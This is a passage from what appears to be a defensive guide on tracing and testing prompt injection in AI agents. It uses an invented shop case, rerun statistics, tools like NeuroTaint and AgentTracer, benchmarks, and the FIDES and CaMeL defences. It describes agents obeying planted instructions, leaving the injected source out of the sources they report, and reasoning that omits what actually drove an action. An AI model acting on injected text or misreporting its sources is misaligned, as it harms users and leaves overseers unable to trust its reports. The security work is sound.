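Records also have to connect to each other. Suppose the log entry for a payment gives "in-3" as the agent's source, but the log has no table linking in-3 to a document. *Correct Answers, Unsupported Findings* (Yun, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested two language models on logs of this kind from 64 agent runs on simulated banking tasks. One of them, Claude Sonnet, found every earlier record that contained the value under investigation. In 28 cases, it needed the missing table to establish which record the agent had cited. It named a record anyway in 26 of those cases and was right in 22, but a reader could not have determined from the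 same logs which 22 were right. Adding the table led both models to give more answers that the evidence supported.

Some effects of a tool call never appear in the agent's log. In a test described in *AgentLoupe* (2026), an agent wrote a script that the computer's scheduler ran later, and the script opened a connection for controlling the machine remotely. Ordinary agent logging can record the call that wrote the script, but not the scheduled run or the connection. A search for processes that the agent started, or for events just after its call, would probably miss the connection too, because the scheduler ran the script after a delay.

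The agent's account must also be unable to edit the log, because a hijacked agent could otherwise remove the evidence. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 71 works related to agent records and found little reporting of protection against later changes.

Full records take up storage and duplicate customers' private data, so the shop needs to limit who can read them. It should also keep each transcript at least as long as any memory note made from it. Otherwise the note can still cause harm after the shop has deleted the evidence of where it came from.

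Wang and colleagues recommend recording individual steps and investing in the ability to rerun decisions, rather than spending a limited budget on ever finer logs. No log, however detailed, shows whether the agent would have acted differently without a particular document.

### Three kinds of influence

In *Ghost in the Agent*, Cai and colleagues distinguish three ways in which untrusted content can influence a sink. Each needs its own method.

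| Influence | Example at the shop | Method |
|---|---|---|
| The content reappears in the call | An address from a customer's message becomes the recipient of an email | Compare the call with earlier content, by wording and by meaning |
| The content changes only the decision | A forum post about a recall leads to a refund with the correct order number and amount | Rerun the decision without the post (a counterfactual test) |
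| The content returns through memory | The agent saves the recall as a note and reads it two weeks later | Keep a record of the note's origin across sessions |

These can occur together. A note retrieved from memory still has to reappear in the later call or change the agent's decision, so finding where the note came from is only part of the trace.

A comparison starts with exact matches, such as an account number, and then looks for shared phrases. If the agent has rewritten the content, software can compare meanings by turning each text into a list of numbers called an embedding. For embeddings **a** and **b**, the usual measure is the cosine of the angle between them:

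similarity = (**a** · **b**) / (|**a**| |**b**|)

A value near 1 means the texts are about much the same thing. Reviewers need to compare long pages in pieces, because one hostile sentence barely changes the embedding of a whole page.

A match doesn't prove that the agent used that source. The same order number may appear in a customer's message and in the shop's database, and an agent that reads three pages about kettles will write text that resembles all three.

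Comparison finds nothing when the content affected only the decision. The reviewer then replaces the suspected content with something neutral and checks whether the agent still makes the call. The definition in *Ghost in the Agent* counts any change in the call as influence. But a model can make different choices from the same context, so a single change may be chance. The difference between two rates is a better measure:

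Δ = P(harmful call | original content) − P(harmful call | neutral content)

The replacement needs some care, because an empty page might itself change what the agent does, for example by making it search elsewhere. *AttriGuard* (2026), which presents a defence based on similar tests, aims for a comparison in which tool results still supply the facts the task needs but no longer steer the agent. That works for a planted instruction, but to test a planted fact, the reviewer has to replace the fact itself.

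*AgentSentry* (2026) also tests whether the user's request caused the harmful call. It replays the decision with the original request and with a fixed substitute, each once with the original tool result and once with a cleaned one. If the harmful call persists with the substitute request but stops when the tool result is cleaned, the tool result is the likelier cause.

Whenever an agent retrieves a note from memory, the software has to restore the record of where the note came from. Without that record, a reviewer may have to match notes to old transcripts by wording and date.

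### A wrong refund, traced back to a web page

In this invented case, the shop's support agent refunded the full price of a kettle because of a scratched lid. The customer had only asked for a new lid and still has the kettle.

| Event | Date | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 June | A customer asks how to descale her K2 kettle |
| 2 | 3 June | The agent fetches a page from the manufacturer's site. It includes a forum post claiming that the K2 is under recall and that shops refund it without a return |
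| 3 | 3 June | The agent saves note 118: "K2 kettle recalled. Full refund, customer keeps item." |
| 4 | 17 June | Another customer reports a scratched lid on the K2 in order 6034 and asks for a new one |
| 5 | 17 June | The agent reads the customer's record: order 6034, one K2, $85 |
| 6 | 17 June | The agent looks up the refund policy: the customer must return the item first, unless it is under recall |
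| 7 | 17 June | The agent searches its memory and retrieves note 118 |
| 8 | 17 June | The agent refunds $85 on order 6034 |

The reviewer starts at event 8 and works back:

1. The order number in the refund call matches events 4 and 5, and the amount matches event 5. Both are correct, so the reviewer has to find out why the agent paid at all.
2. The policy in event 6 allows a full refund without a return only during a recall. In this session, only note 118 mentions one.
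3. The memory log identifies event 3 as the step that created the note.
4. Before event 3, the context contained the first customer's question and the web page. Only the page mentions a recall, and the note repeats its claim in different words.
5. In the stored copy of the page, the author of the post is an ordinary forum user. The manufacturer's own recall list doesn't include the K2.

Event 2 is therefore the likely injection point. The path from there to the refund call includes all three kinds of influence. The post's claim reappears in the note, returns through memory two weeks later, and then changes the decision to pay without appearing in the refund call.

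The trace depends on records that many systems don't keep. Without the note's identifier, it would stop at event 7. If the shop had saved only a link to the post and the manufacturer had since deleted it, the reviewer could find the note but not see what it was based on.

The reviewer now knows how the post could have caused the refund. But the agent might have issued it anyway, perhaps because it misread the policy or was trying to please the customer. The reviewer can test this by rerunning the session.

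### Twenty reruns with the post and twenty without it

The reviewer sets up the test as follows:

1. Restore the model version, settings, system prompt, tools and memory as they were just before event 2, and check that the rebuilt context matches the stored one exactly.
2. Replace the real tools with copies, so that no rerun sends money or email.
3. In 20 runs, return the original page. In the other 20, return the same page with a harmless forum post of similar length in place of the false one.
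4. Let the agent produce everything after event 2 afresh, including any memory notes. Then give it the second customer's message in a new session that can read those notes.
5. Count the runs in which the agent pays a full refund without a return.

Step 4 is easy to get wrong. If the test memory still contains the original note 118, the agent will read about the recall in June's second session even in the runs without the post, and the post will look harmless. Replies and reasoning written after event 2 can cause the same error if they repeat the claim.

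Suppose these are the results:

| Page content | Wrong refunds | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| With the false post | 17 of 20 | 85% |
| With a harmless post | 2 of 20 | 10% |

The difference is 75 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 46 to 87. If the post had no effect, a gap this large would occur by chance about three times in a million (Fisher's exact test).

Repeating a test matters because an agent can act differently from the same starting point. In *The Window Is in the Reasoning*, Jia, Liu and colleagues (2026) replayed attacks from AgentDojo up to the moment when the agent read a planted instruction, then let the agent continue from there several times. Without written reasoning, two runs of the same task agreed in 90% to 99% of cases for most of the models. With reasoning, the range was 65% to 94%. For one small model, Qwen3-8B, identifying the more likely outcome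 with 90% probability took 3 to 11 runs on three of the four task sets. If a reviewer reran the kettle case once with the post and once without it, there would be a 77% chance (0.85 × 0.90) that the first run would produce a refund and the second would not. Nearly a quarter of such tests would mislead the reviewer or be inconclusive.

The 40 reruns are strong evidence that the post makes the wrong refund much more likely under the tested conditions. They can't prove that the post caused the refund on 17 June, because the agent sometimes makes the same mistake without it. But if the two rates were exact, at least 88% (0.75 ÷ 0.85) of the wrong refunds in the runs with the post would not have happened without it, so the post is very probably the cause.

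The forum user may have confused the K2 with another kettle, so the result doesn't establish that anyone attacked the shop. The post led to the refund only because the agent saved a stranger's claim as fact and the payment tool didn't check for a recall. The two refunds without the post suggest a separate fault in how the agent applies the policy. If the provider has replaced the model since June, the reruns used the new model, and the old one might have behaved differently.

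A removal test can also be inconclusive. Yun and colleagues reran the one incident that qualified for their test, twice with the suspected input and twice without it. The harmful action didn't recur in any of the four reruns, so they couldn't tell whether the input had mattered. Removing one source may also change little if another contains the same claim. In that case, the reviewer can remove all the suspected sources together, then put them back one at a time.

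Rerunning only the second session, with and without note 118, takes less compute. It tests whether the note led to the refund, but not whether the page led to the note.

### NeuroTaint

Cai and colleagues built NeuroTaint to automate much of this work. It records sources, memory operations and sinks in a graph that persists across sessions. At each sink, it compares the call with earlier untrusted content. If nothing matches, it describes the context to a language model, with the suspected content neutralised, and has the model predict whether the agent would still make the call. This takes 457 tokens on average, far fewer than a set of reruns, but the result is one model's prediction of what another would do.

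The main test used TaintBench, a set of 400 scenarios across 20 agent frameworks. In half of them, content from a source influences a sink. NeuroTaint found 187 of the 200 positive cases and wrongly flagged 16 of the 200 negative ones, for a precision of 0.921 (the share of alerts that were correct), a recall of 0.935 (the share of real cases found) and an F1 score, which combines the two, of 0.928. FIDES, which applies rules to labelled data flows, had an F1 of 0.522.

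The researchers built TaintBench themselves and grouped its positive cases by the kinds of evidence NeuroTaint searches for, so the comparison probably favours their tool. On two older benchmarks that label unsafe actions, the two systems scored almost the same.

TaintBench also labels whether untrusted content reached a sink, not whether it caused harm. If a customer gives an order number and the agent uses it in a legitimate refund, an alert would be correct by TaintBench's definition but of no interest to a security team.

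NeuroTaint flagged all 14 negative scenarios in which the agent's output only shared a topic with the source. These scenarios account for most of its false alarms, and such overlap is common in ordinary work.

NeuroTaint's false alarm rate may be higher in real use. According to the paper, "safe-control policies" had a stricter similarity threshold of 0.95, compared with 0.60 for ordinary comparisons. If those policies applied to the negative scenarios, NeuroTaint was less likely to flag them than with its normal settings. The researchers also ran every scenario five times and took a majority vote, whereas a real session happens once.

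The agents in the main test used GPT-4.1 mini, an old and small model. With Claude Opus 4.6, recall fell to 0.547. Cai and colleagues explain that stronger models stop some attacks before they reach a sink, but the labels still count those scenarios as positive. The lower figure therefore counts stopped attacks as well as real attacks that NeuroTaint missed, so it can't show how well NeuroTaint works on newer agents.

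In a second review, Claude Opus 4.6 judged which of the 203 flagged cases were unsafe. It accepted 179 of the 187 correct alerts and rejected all 16 false ones. However, its instructions gave topical overlap as a reason to call a case safe and defined the benchmark's test markers as unsafe, so it had help that a reviewer of real incidents wouldn't have.

### AgentTracer

NeuroTaint looks for influence at every sink. Yao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *AgentTracer*, start from a call that someone has already identified as harmful:

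1. AgentTracer finds the call in the log and selects the part of the log between the latest user request and that call.
2. It uses the agent's written reasoning to connect each tool call to the content that prompted it, and checks those connections against the calls that succeeded.
3. It works out what the user's request authorised and marks calls with an unauthorised action, target or argument, much as a reviewer does when classifying misuse.
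4. It follows the marked calls backwards. If they lead to content from outside, it reports that content as the source and the log line where it entered as the injection point.

In tests on 600 successful attacks from two benchmarks, mixed with logs of 1,800 normal requests and 9,000 normal tool calls, AgentTracer identified the exact injection point in 94.17% of attacks. Its path precision, the share of calls in the reconstructed attack that were part of the actual attack, was 93.56%. It recovered about 90% of the attack's calls.

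These results assume that the reviewer already knows which call was harmful, that the log is intact and that it includes the agent's reasoning. The tests also covered only successful injections. On 100 logs without an injection, AgentTracer wrongly marked 3.52% of the legitimate steps, but the researchers didn't run the full trace on those logs. The study therefore doesn't measure how often AgentTracer would attribute an agent's own mistake to a web page.

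In the kettle case, AgentTracer would select the part of the log starting at event 4, so it could reach note 118 but not the page from 3 June. As described, the method would also leave out content from an earlier turn of the same session. Yao and colleagues propose extending it to search for the call that created a stored entry and then trace the session in which that call was made. In an exploratory test of 45 cases, the extended method found the injection point more than 85% of the time, though they consider the sample too small to generalize from.

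The researchers also ran NeuroTaint on 100 of their attacks. It detected 98% of them but identified the right injection point in only 40%, while AgentTracer did so in 94%. They had to rebuild some competing methods from published descriptions, which may have made those methods less accurate. Still, the results suggest that a tool can be good at detecting influence but poor at locating where it began.

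### How many alerts would be correct

NeuroTaint's precision of 0.921 comes from a benchmark in which half the cases are positive. A team that ran it on every session would see far fewer. If *p* is the share of positive cases, *r* is recall and *f* is the share of negative cases flagged by mistake, then:

precision = *rp* / (*rp* + *f*(1 − *p*))

TaintBench gives *r* = 0.935 and *f* = 16/200 = 0.08. For 10,000 cases, this means:

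| Positive cases | Correct alerts | False alerts | Share of alerts that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4,675 | 400 | 92% |
| 10% | 935 | 720 | 56% |
| 1% | 94 | 792 | 11% |
| 0.1% | 9 | 799 | 1% |

At 1%, only about one alert in ten would be correct, even though the tool itself is exactly as good as before.

The false alarm rate would also change with the kind of work. A support agent that looks up a product and then writes about it regularly produces topical overlap, which made up 7% of TaintBench's negative cases. NeuroTaint flagged 2 of the 186 negative cases without such overlap. If 1% of all cases were positive, nearly half the alerts would be correct at that rate, but only about 4% would be correct if overlap made up a fifth of the negative cases.

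For this agent, influence is far more common than 1%, because nearly every refund depends on something a customer wrote. Harmful influence is rare, so a team searching for it would have to sort through many alerts that correctly detect harmless influence, as well as the false ones.

The odds are much better after an incident, because a reviewer who starts from a refund known to be wrong may have only a handful of possible sources to check, and there is a good chance that one of them is responsible. Tools like NeuroTaint are therefore more useful for ranking possible sources in an investigation than for monitoring every session, unless a second check removes most of the false alarms.

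### Whether written reasoning counts as evidence

Many agents write out their reasoning before they act, but that reasoning may not explain the tool call. Wang and colleagues distinguish links that the software recorded, links that someone inferred later, and links that the agent only declared. They class stated reasoning as declared, the weakest kind, because a model can act on a memory it never mentions or cite a passage it didn't use.

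Experimental evidence supports this caution. *Mind the GAP* (2026) cites a study in which models that had used a hint mentioned it in their reasoning in fewer than 20% of cases. In one of the banking runs by Jia and colleagues, a planted instruction told the agent to change the account password. Halfway through, the agent had concluded in its reasoning that the user's message was unclear, and had not mentioned a password or the planted text. It then changed the password, and did so again in all four continuations from that point.

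An agent's list of its sources can omit the source of an attack. While testing published attacks, Yun and colleagues recorded four harmful incidents in which the agent had to name the inputs behind each action. In all four, the list for the first harmful action omitted the document containing the attack, although two of the agents had cited it earlier. *Agent-Sentry* (2026), which describes a separate defence despite the similar name, warns its reviewing model that agents sometimes follow an instruction they retrieved but say the value came from the user.

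A mention of the planted instruction in an agent's reasoning also doesn't prove that the instruction influenced the agent. In the banking tasks where outcomes varied, the agent discussed the planted instruction in its reasoning in nearly half the runs where it resisted the attack. A reviewer who searched the reasoning for suspicious text would flag those runs along with the successful attacks.

*A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) concludes that audits based on reasoning are unsound if the reasoning doesn't reflect the model's actual computation. That is a good argument against relying on reasoning alone, but the text still has some value. Jia and colleagues cut the reasoning off partway and let the agent continue. On the banking tasks with varying outcomes, the continuations matched the original outcome in 73% of cases when the first 30% of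 the reasoning was kept, and in 84% when 70% was kept. The written text evidently affected what the agent did next. In AgentTracer's tests, replacing the graph built from reasoning with one based on the order of the calls reduced accuracy in locating the injection point from 91% to 74%.

Reviewers can use the agent's reasoning to decide where to look, then check what they find against the tool records. If the kettle agent wrote on 17 June that the K2 was under recall, the reviewer would find note 118 sooner, but the finding should cite the memory log, the stored page and the reruns. The reviewer would still need to test the note if the agent wrote only that the customer seemed unhappy.

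## Testing whether a suspected path works

Reviewers use a trace to explain a harmful call that has already happened. But often a reviewer has only a suspicion, for example that a delivery note disguised as a passed identity check could lead the shop's agent to email out someone else's details. To find out, the reviewer has to try the attack on a copy of the system.

### Setting up a safe test

1. Get written permission from the system's owner, stating what the test may touch and who can stop it. A path that includes the courier's server needs the courier's permission too.
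2. Build an isolated copy, as for the kettle reruns, including the code that formats tool results. The imitation mail and payment services should record what they receive. Then try to reach the internet from the copy, since Anthropic's testers wrongly believed that their simulation was closed.
3. Fill the copy with invented customers and put a unique code in each file, so that the reviewer can recognise the data wherever it turns up.
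4. Describe the attacker: what they can write, what they can see, what they know about the system and how many attempts they get.
5. Define success as a change in the copy's final state, before the first run. Here, it is the arrival of a test customer's file at an address that isn't on that customer's record.
6. Plan control runs without an attack.
7. Restore the copy after every run, including its memory.

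The attacker's access in step 4 has to be realistic. Li, Wen and colleagues (2026) criticise the AgentDojo benchmark for planting hostile text in the body of a person's own website, where an outsider normally can't write. Their benchmark, *AgentDyn*, is modelled on AgentDojo but puts the text in an advertisement on the page. At the shop, the tester should enter the delivery note through the customer's form, because the form may shorten or reject text that the database would accept.

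Step 5 depends on the final state because the agent's own account can be wrong. *BLINDSPOT* (Asif, Mohammadi Amiri and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of long agent sessions, compared how many unsafe outcomes different kinds of evidence missed. Judging by the agent's final reply missed 22%, while automatic checks of actions and state missed 7%. Adding a language model's judgement to those checks reduced this to 3%. Misses were counted against the benchmark's own final labels, which rely partly on the same automatic checks, so the comparison favours those checks.

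Reviewers have to check the whole state of the copy, not only the part the test was meant to change. In an attack that Yao and colleagues describe, a web page causes an agent to register an attacker's login key and later clear its working memory. A reviewer who checked only whether the memory had been cleared would miss the key.

The shop needs two controls. In one, the delivery note is harmless and everything else stays the same. In the other, the customer really has passed the identity check and asks for their own file, which the agent should send. Without the second control, an agent that refuses everything would look secure. On AgentDyn, no attack succeeded against agents protected by CaMeL, but those agents also completed none of their tasks. (*AutoDojo*'s authors left CaMeL out of their own AgentDyn tests because it needs extensive policies written for each set of tasks, so the zeros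 may partly reflect missing policies.)

Some runs will end because a tool breaks. Asif and colleagues count these separately as indeterminate, since they show neither resistance nor failure.

### Measuring each stage separately

A single success rate doesn't show where a path stopped. In this invented test, the reviewer records four stages over 50 runs with the hostile delivery note and 50 with a harmless one:

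| Stage | Evidence | Hostile note | Harmless note |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model received the note | The exact text sent to the model | 40 | 41 |
| The decision changed | The agent skipped its usual lookup in the login system | 22 | 2 |
| The agent attempted the call | The log has an email call with the file and a wrong address | 12 | 0 |
| The effect occurred | The imitation mailbox received the file | 0 | 0 |

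In 10 of the 50 runs, the agent never opened the record with the hostile note, so those runs provide no evidence about the model's judgement. It attempted the harmful call in 30% of the other 40 runs.

The agent sometimes skips the lookup anyway, so the hostile note probably accounts for about 20 of the 22 changed decisions.

No file arrived because the mail tool accepts only the address on the customer's record. The 50 runs tested this check only 12 times. If the check is ordinary code, the reviewer can read it and use the 12 blocked calls to confirm that it works. If the check is another language model, 12 blocked calls are weak evidence. The reviewer also needs a separate test in which the agent first changes the address on the record, since the mail tool would then accept the new address.

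An attack success rate can mislead on its own. On AgentDyn, attacks succeeded in 11.9% of cases against each of two older models, Llama 3.3 70B and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Without an attack, Llama completed 10% of the tasks and Claude completed 60%. Llama may often have failed before it reached the hostile text, in which case its attack success rate is a poor measure of its resistance.

### What a run of failures can rule out

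If each run has the same chance *p* of success and the runs are independent, the chance of seeing no success in *n* runs is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives the highest rate that the test hasn't ruled out, known as a one-sided 95% bound:

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

| Runs without a success | The true rate could still be as high as |
|---|---|
| 12 | 22.1% |
| 20 | 13.9% |
| 50 | 5.8% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
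| 299 | 1.0% |

(Rashidi gives 16.1% for 20 runs, using a two-sided interval.)

A rate well below 5.8% can still matter, because an attacker can keep trying. The chance of at least one success in *n* independent attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. At 1% per attempt, an attacker who tries 100 times has about a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. A test of 50 runs would miss such a path about 61% of the time (0.99⁵⁰), so it is a fairly small test if anyone can message the shop for free.

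### When attempts aren't independent

Both calculations assume that one attempt reveals nothing about the next. This can fail in several ways.

Repeating the same text with the same settings mostly tests that text. Rashidi set the models to vary their answers as little as possible, which makes repeated runs nearly identical. Fifty such runs can't bound the success rate of other wordings. Runs can also affect each other through memory the reviewer forgot to clear.

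An average success rate can combine cases with very different risks. Suppose one customer record in a hundred is formatted so that the attack always works, and the attack never works on the others. The average is 1%, but 100 attempts on one randomly chosen record still have only a 1% chance of any success. Applying the average to every record would wrongly give 63%, even if the runs on each record are independent.

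In published tests, repeated attacks succeeded more often than single ones, but less often than they would have if every attempt had the same independent chance. According to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, attacks in a test by the security firm Gray Swan succeeded against that 2025 model in 4.7% of single attempts, 33.6% of cases with ten attempts and 63% with 100. With an independent 4.7% chance per attempt, the last two figures would be 38% and 99%. In BLINDSPOT, GPT-5.6 Sol failed in 3% of configurations when each ran once and in 11% when each ran ten times, but independent 3% chances would give 26% for ten runs. Evidently, some cases are much harder to attack than others.

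An attacker who learns from each failure is more likely to succeed on later attempts. The reviewer should therefore report the number of attempts, what changed between them and how many different cases the test included.

### What the general benchmarks cover

Benchmarks can supply test cases and show which conditions matter, but their coverage differs a lot. InjecAgent and AgentDojo date from 2024, and the other two from 2026.

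| Benchmark | Typical case | User turns | Saved memory | Adaptive attacker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InjecAgent | One step with 2 tools | One | No | No |
| AgentDojo | 3.5 steps with about 20 tools | One | No | Not in its standard attack |
| AgentDyn | 7.1 steps with about 33 tools | One | No | Only in a small extra test |
| BLINDSPOT | A conversation averaging 14.7 turns | Many | In 4 of its 22 attack families | Yes, when the user is the attacker |

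InjecAgent has 1,054 cases that each test an isolated step, so it measures whether the agent attempts the attacker's call but not whether the call has an effect. Its best-known result, that GPT-4 followed planted instructions 24% of the time, is now out of date.

*PI-Hunter* (2026) says that AgentDojo simulates whole tasks in banking, travel, Slack and office work. An agent can plan most of these tasks in advance, since only 6 of the 97 require it to change its plan in response to something it reads. A defence can therefore score well by making the agent stick to its first plan, but that would cause problems in ordinary work.

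AgentDyn has 60 tasks and 560 attack cases in shopping, GitHub and daily life. The agent has to follow some of the instructions it reads, such as a request to enter a code sent by email. *AutoDojo* (2026), which also tests defences, sorts the tasks by how much the user specified: 18 are fully specified, 30 leave a detail open and 12 leave the action open. For open tasks, a reviewer has to decide before testing which actions count as unauthorised.

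Li and colleagues also told the agents to finish every task without asking the user for confirmation. That instruction keeps automated tests running, but it removes a protection that a real product may have. The results may therefore overstate the risk to products that ask for confirmation.

BLINDSPOT has 35 scenarios in areas such as finance and customer service. Hostile content can come from a user, a tool, the environment or memory. The controls closely match the attack scenarios but contain a permitted request. When Asif and colleagues allowed longer conversations, every model failed more often. GPT-4o, an older model, took the forbidden action in 5% of one-turn attacks and 22% of full-length ones.

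The design is more useful than the exact rates, which Asif and colleagues call preliminary. Some of the reported figures contradict each other. They report that Llama-3.3-70B completed 97% of harmless runs and wrongly refused 10%, though each run can have only one outcome. They also report that GPT-5.6 Sol refused at first and then took the unsafe action in 4% of attacks, though only 2% of all attacks ended with an unsafe action.

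MemoryDojo is a closer match than any of these four for a path through stored notes, as is TACT-Bench for pressure from a customer and MCP Security Bench for a tool definition.

### Fixed texts and attackers who adapt

A fixed test uses hostile text written in advance. It is easy to repeat and useful for comparing two versions of a system, but developers can train models on the same text. Li and colleagues suspect this has happened with AgentDyn's standard attack, which presents the hostile instruction as an important message. The attack succeeded in 37.8% of cases against GPT-4o, 5.0% against GPT-5.1 and 0.9% against Claude Sonnet 4.5.

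Li and colleagues then wrote attacks to suit AgentDyn's scenarios, and the success rate rose to 5.6% for GPT-5.1 and 3.0% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. These rates are still low, but they consider their attacks weak against recent models, so the low rates don't show that the models are safe.

BLINDSPOT uses a simulated attacker that reads each reply before writing the next message. All 13 models took unsafe actions more often against this attacker than against one that couldn't see the replies. The rate rose from 1% to 4% for Claude Opus 4.6 and from 11% to 22% for GPT-4o. BLINDSPOT adapts only attacks made by the user, so a planted web page or document needs a separate test, in which the tester rewrites the planted text after seeing what the agent did.

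Nasr, Carlini and colleagues found in *The attacker moves second* (2025) that defences which passed fixed tests often failed against attackers who adapted to them. A pass on fixed texts therefore applies only to those texts, and a reviewer should then have someone who knows how the defence works try to get around it. That person should have a set number of attempts and keep every failed version, so that others can judge how hard they tried. Tools can automate some of this work. For example, AgentVigil, described in *PI-Hunter*, repeatedly modifies attack templates without access to the agent's internal state.

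### Published results for 2026 models

The largest set of comparable figures comes from Gray Swan's benchmark for indirect prompt injection. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) gives the share of cases in which an attacker succeeded within 15 attempts:

| Model | Attack succeeded within 15 attempts |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.0% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 2.6% |
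| Claude Opus 4.8 | 5.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 5.9% |
| Muse Spark | 16.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 20.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 20.8% |

With a single attempt, the rates were 0.2% for Opus 5 and 0.5% for Opus 4.8. The benchmark was the same for all the models, so the large gap between the Claude models and the others is meaningful for that test. But Anthropic reported the results for its own new model, and multiplying the single-attempt rates by 100 doesn't give the rates for 100 attempts.

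Results also depend on the agent's task and the safeguards around the model. VentureBeat reports Anthropic's coding results for Opus 4.8 against an adaptive automated attacker. The Opus 4.6 figures are less certain because they come from a second-hand summary by SuperAlign.

| Model and work | Attempts | Without safeguards | With safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8, coding | 1 | 7.03% | 2.09% |
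| Opus 4.6, coding | 200 | 0% | 0% |
| Opus 4.6, operating a computer's screen | 200 | 78.6% | 57.1% |

Opus 4.6 appears perfectly safe at one kind of work and unsafe at another. It also appears safer at coding than the newer Opus 4.8, even with 200 times as many attempts against it. A stronger attacker or different tasks could easily explain the difference between the models, so the table isn't evidence that the newer one is worse.

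For browsing, The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that no attack succeeded against Opus 5 in 129 scenarios. Even if those scenarios were a random sample of real attacks, the true attack success rate could still be about 2.3%. The result also applies to Anthropic's own software, so a company that uses the same model in a different browser agent can't assume it has the same protection.

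OpenAI describes GPT-6 Astra as significantly more robust to jailbreaks than GPT-5.6 Sol, including over longer sessions. In a jailbreak, the user tries to get the model to break its developer's rules. A model that resists this may still follow instructions in a supplier's email.

Scores from different tests can't go into one ranking, as GPT-5.6 Sol's results show. Gray Swan's test allowed 15 attempts with planted text, and attackers succeeded in 20.0% of cases. TACT-Bench used a persistent customer, and the model called a forbidden tool in 12.4% of attacks. BLINDSPOT mixed several kinds of attack, and the model took an unsafe action in 2% of them. An average of these three scores would have no clear meaning. How capable a model looks also depends on the test, since Llama 3.3 70B completed 97% of harmless tasks in BLINDSPOT and 10% in AgentDyn.

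Developers add to the problem by publishing different measures and using different outside testers, as VentureBeat found when it compared their disclosures. A review that cites a published score should therefore give the model version, the test, the kind of work, the number of attempts, the safeguards and whether the attacker could adapt. The score can help a team choose a model to try, but the shop still has to test its own delivery notes, because none of these benchmarks includes the code that passes those notes to the model.

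## Choosing fixes and deciding when a finding is closed

A team can block a confirmed path at several points. In the invoice case, it could keep strangers' emails away from the agent, stop the account number in an email from reaching the payment call, or have the payment service reject unrecognized accounts. Each fix has different drawbacks and leaves different attacks possible.

### Five places to break the path

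| Where the fix acts | Example | What it stops | What it misses | What it costs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source | The agent no longer sees email from unknown senders | Anything that arrives by that route | The same text on a web page or in a saved note | Every task that needs the source |
| Separation | A second model reads the email and passes on only the fields the task needs | Most planted instructions | A false value in a permitted field | Extra model calls and some failed tasks |
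| Decision | Software blocks a payment if untrusted text influenced it | Actions that outside text caused | Data with the wrong label | Ordinary tasks that depend on outside text |
| Tool | The payment service accepts only accounts on the supplier register | Payments to any other account, whatever misled the agent | A wrong payment to a registered supplier | Work whenever a supplier changes banks |
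| Effect | Payments wait a day before they leave the bank | Lasting harm from mistakes that someone notices in time | Mistakes that nobody notices, and leaked data | Delay |

A fix near the end of the path usually covers more attacks, because it doesn't depend on how the hostile text arrived or how the attacker worded it. For payments, deletions and permission changes, the team should therefore fix the tool first and use the earlier fixes to reduce how often the agent goes wrong. Email is harder, because a mail server can check the recipient but can't easily tell whether a paragraph contains someone else's secrets. The team has to rely more on separation and on controls over the decision in that case.

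### How FIDES and CaMeL work

Information-flow control attaches labels to data and uses them to decide which actions a program may take. Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, describe FIDES, a system built on this idea at Microsoft. An integrity label marks data as trusted (T) or untrusted (U), and a confidentiality label lists who may read it. When the agent combines two pieces of data, the software joins their labels with an operation written ⊔, which keeps the more cautious result:

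- T ⊔ U = U
- {Ana, Ben, Carla} ⊔ {Ben, Carla, Dev} = {Ben, Carla}

A summary of one trusted and one untrusted document is therefore untrusted, and only people who could read both documents may receive it.

In an ordinary agent, the first untrusted tool result would make the whole context untrusted and block most later actions. FIDES avoids this by hiding such results from the model that plans the work. Suppose a manager asks the agent to summarise her last three emails and send the summary to a colleague:

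1. The agent calls the mail tool. The software labels the emails untrusted, stores them in a variable and shows the agent only the variable's name.
2. The agent asks a second, quarantined model, which has no tools, to summarise the variable. The software stores the summary in another untrusted variable.
3. The agent proposes a message to the colleague, with the second variable as the text.
4. Ordinary code checks the labels. The agent chose the tool and the recipient from the manager's request alone, so both are trusted. The policy can also require that the colleague is allowed to read the emails.
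5. If the call passes, the software inserts the summary and sends the message. Otherwise it blocks the call.

A hostile email can still spoil the summary, for example by getting the quarantined model to return an empty one. It can't change the recipient, because the model that chose the recipient never saw the email.

Some tasks require the agent to know what the hidden text contains. FIDES lets the agent either open the variable, which makes the context untrusted, or ask the quarantined model a question with a restricted answer, such as yes or no. A policy may then accept a yes-or-no answer in a trusted action, since a single bit can't carry an instruction. But if the question is whether a customer has passed the identity check, a false "yes" could release someone else's file.

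CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues published in 2025, fixes the plan in advance. As *CaMeLoT* (2026) describes it, a planning model turns the user's request into a program in a restricted form of Python, and an interpreter runs the program and makes the tool calls. A quarantined model extracts values from outside text, and the interpreter tags each value with its sources and permitted readers. Before each call, a policy checks the arguments and their tags and returns "allow" or "deny".

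The plan in CaMeL can't depend on what the tools return, whereas an agent using FIDES can read a result if it accepts tighter restrictions afterwards. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) identifies another weakness, which is that Python features such as dynamic typing make it hard to prove before a program runs where its data will go.

### The cost in ordinary tasks

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo with GPT-4o. Without policy checks, 152 attacks succeeded against a basic agent and 21 against FIDES. With the checks, no attacks succeeded against either agent, once the researchers excluded cases that the benchmark had misjudged or the policy permitted. The checks therefore provide the security, and hiding text mainly helps the agent stay useful while they are in place.

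Averaged over the benchmark's four areas of work, the basic agent completed 84% of ordinary tasks without checks and 42% with them. FIDES with checks completed 50%. The loss of only 6.3% that Costa and colleagues highlight comes from a stronger model, o1, with the checks switched off, so it doesn't measure how much the protection reduces task completion. A stronger model does help in travel tasks with checks, where FIDES completed 41% with GPT-4o and 68% with o1.

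Harmless tasks can fail even when the policy works as intended. In one type of banking task, the user asks the agent to read a file and schedule the payment it describes. Reading the file makes the context untrusted, so the software blocks the payment even though there is no attack.

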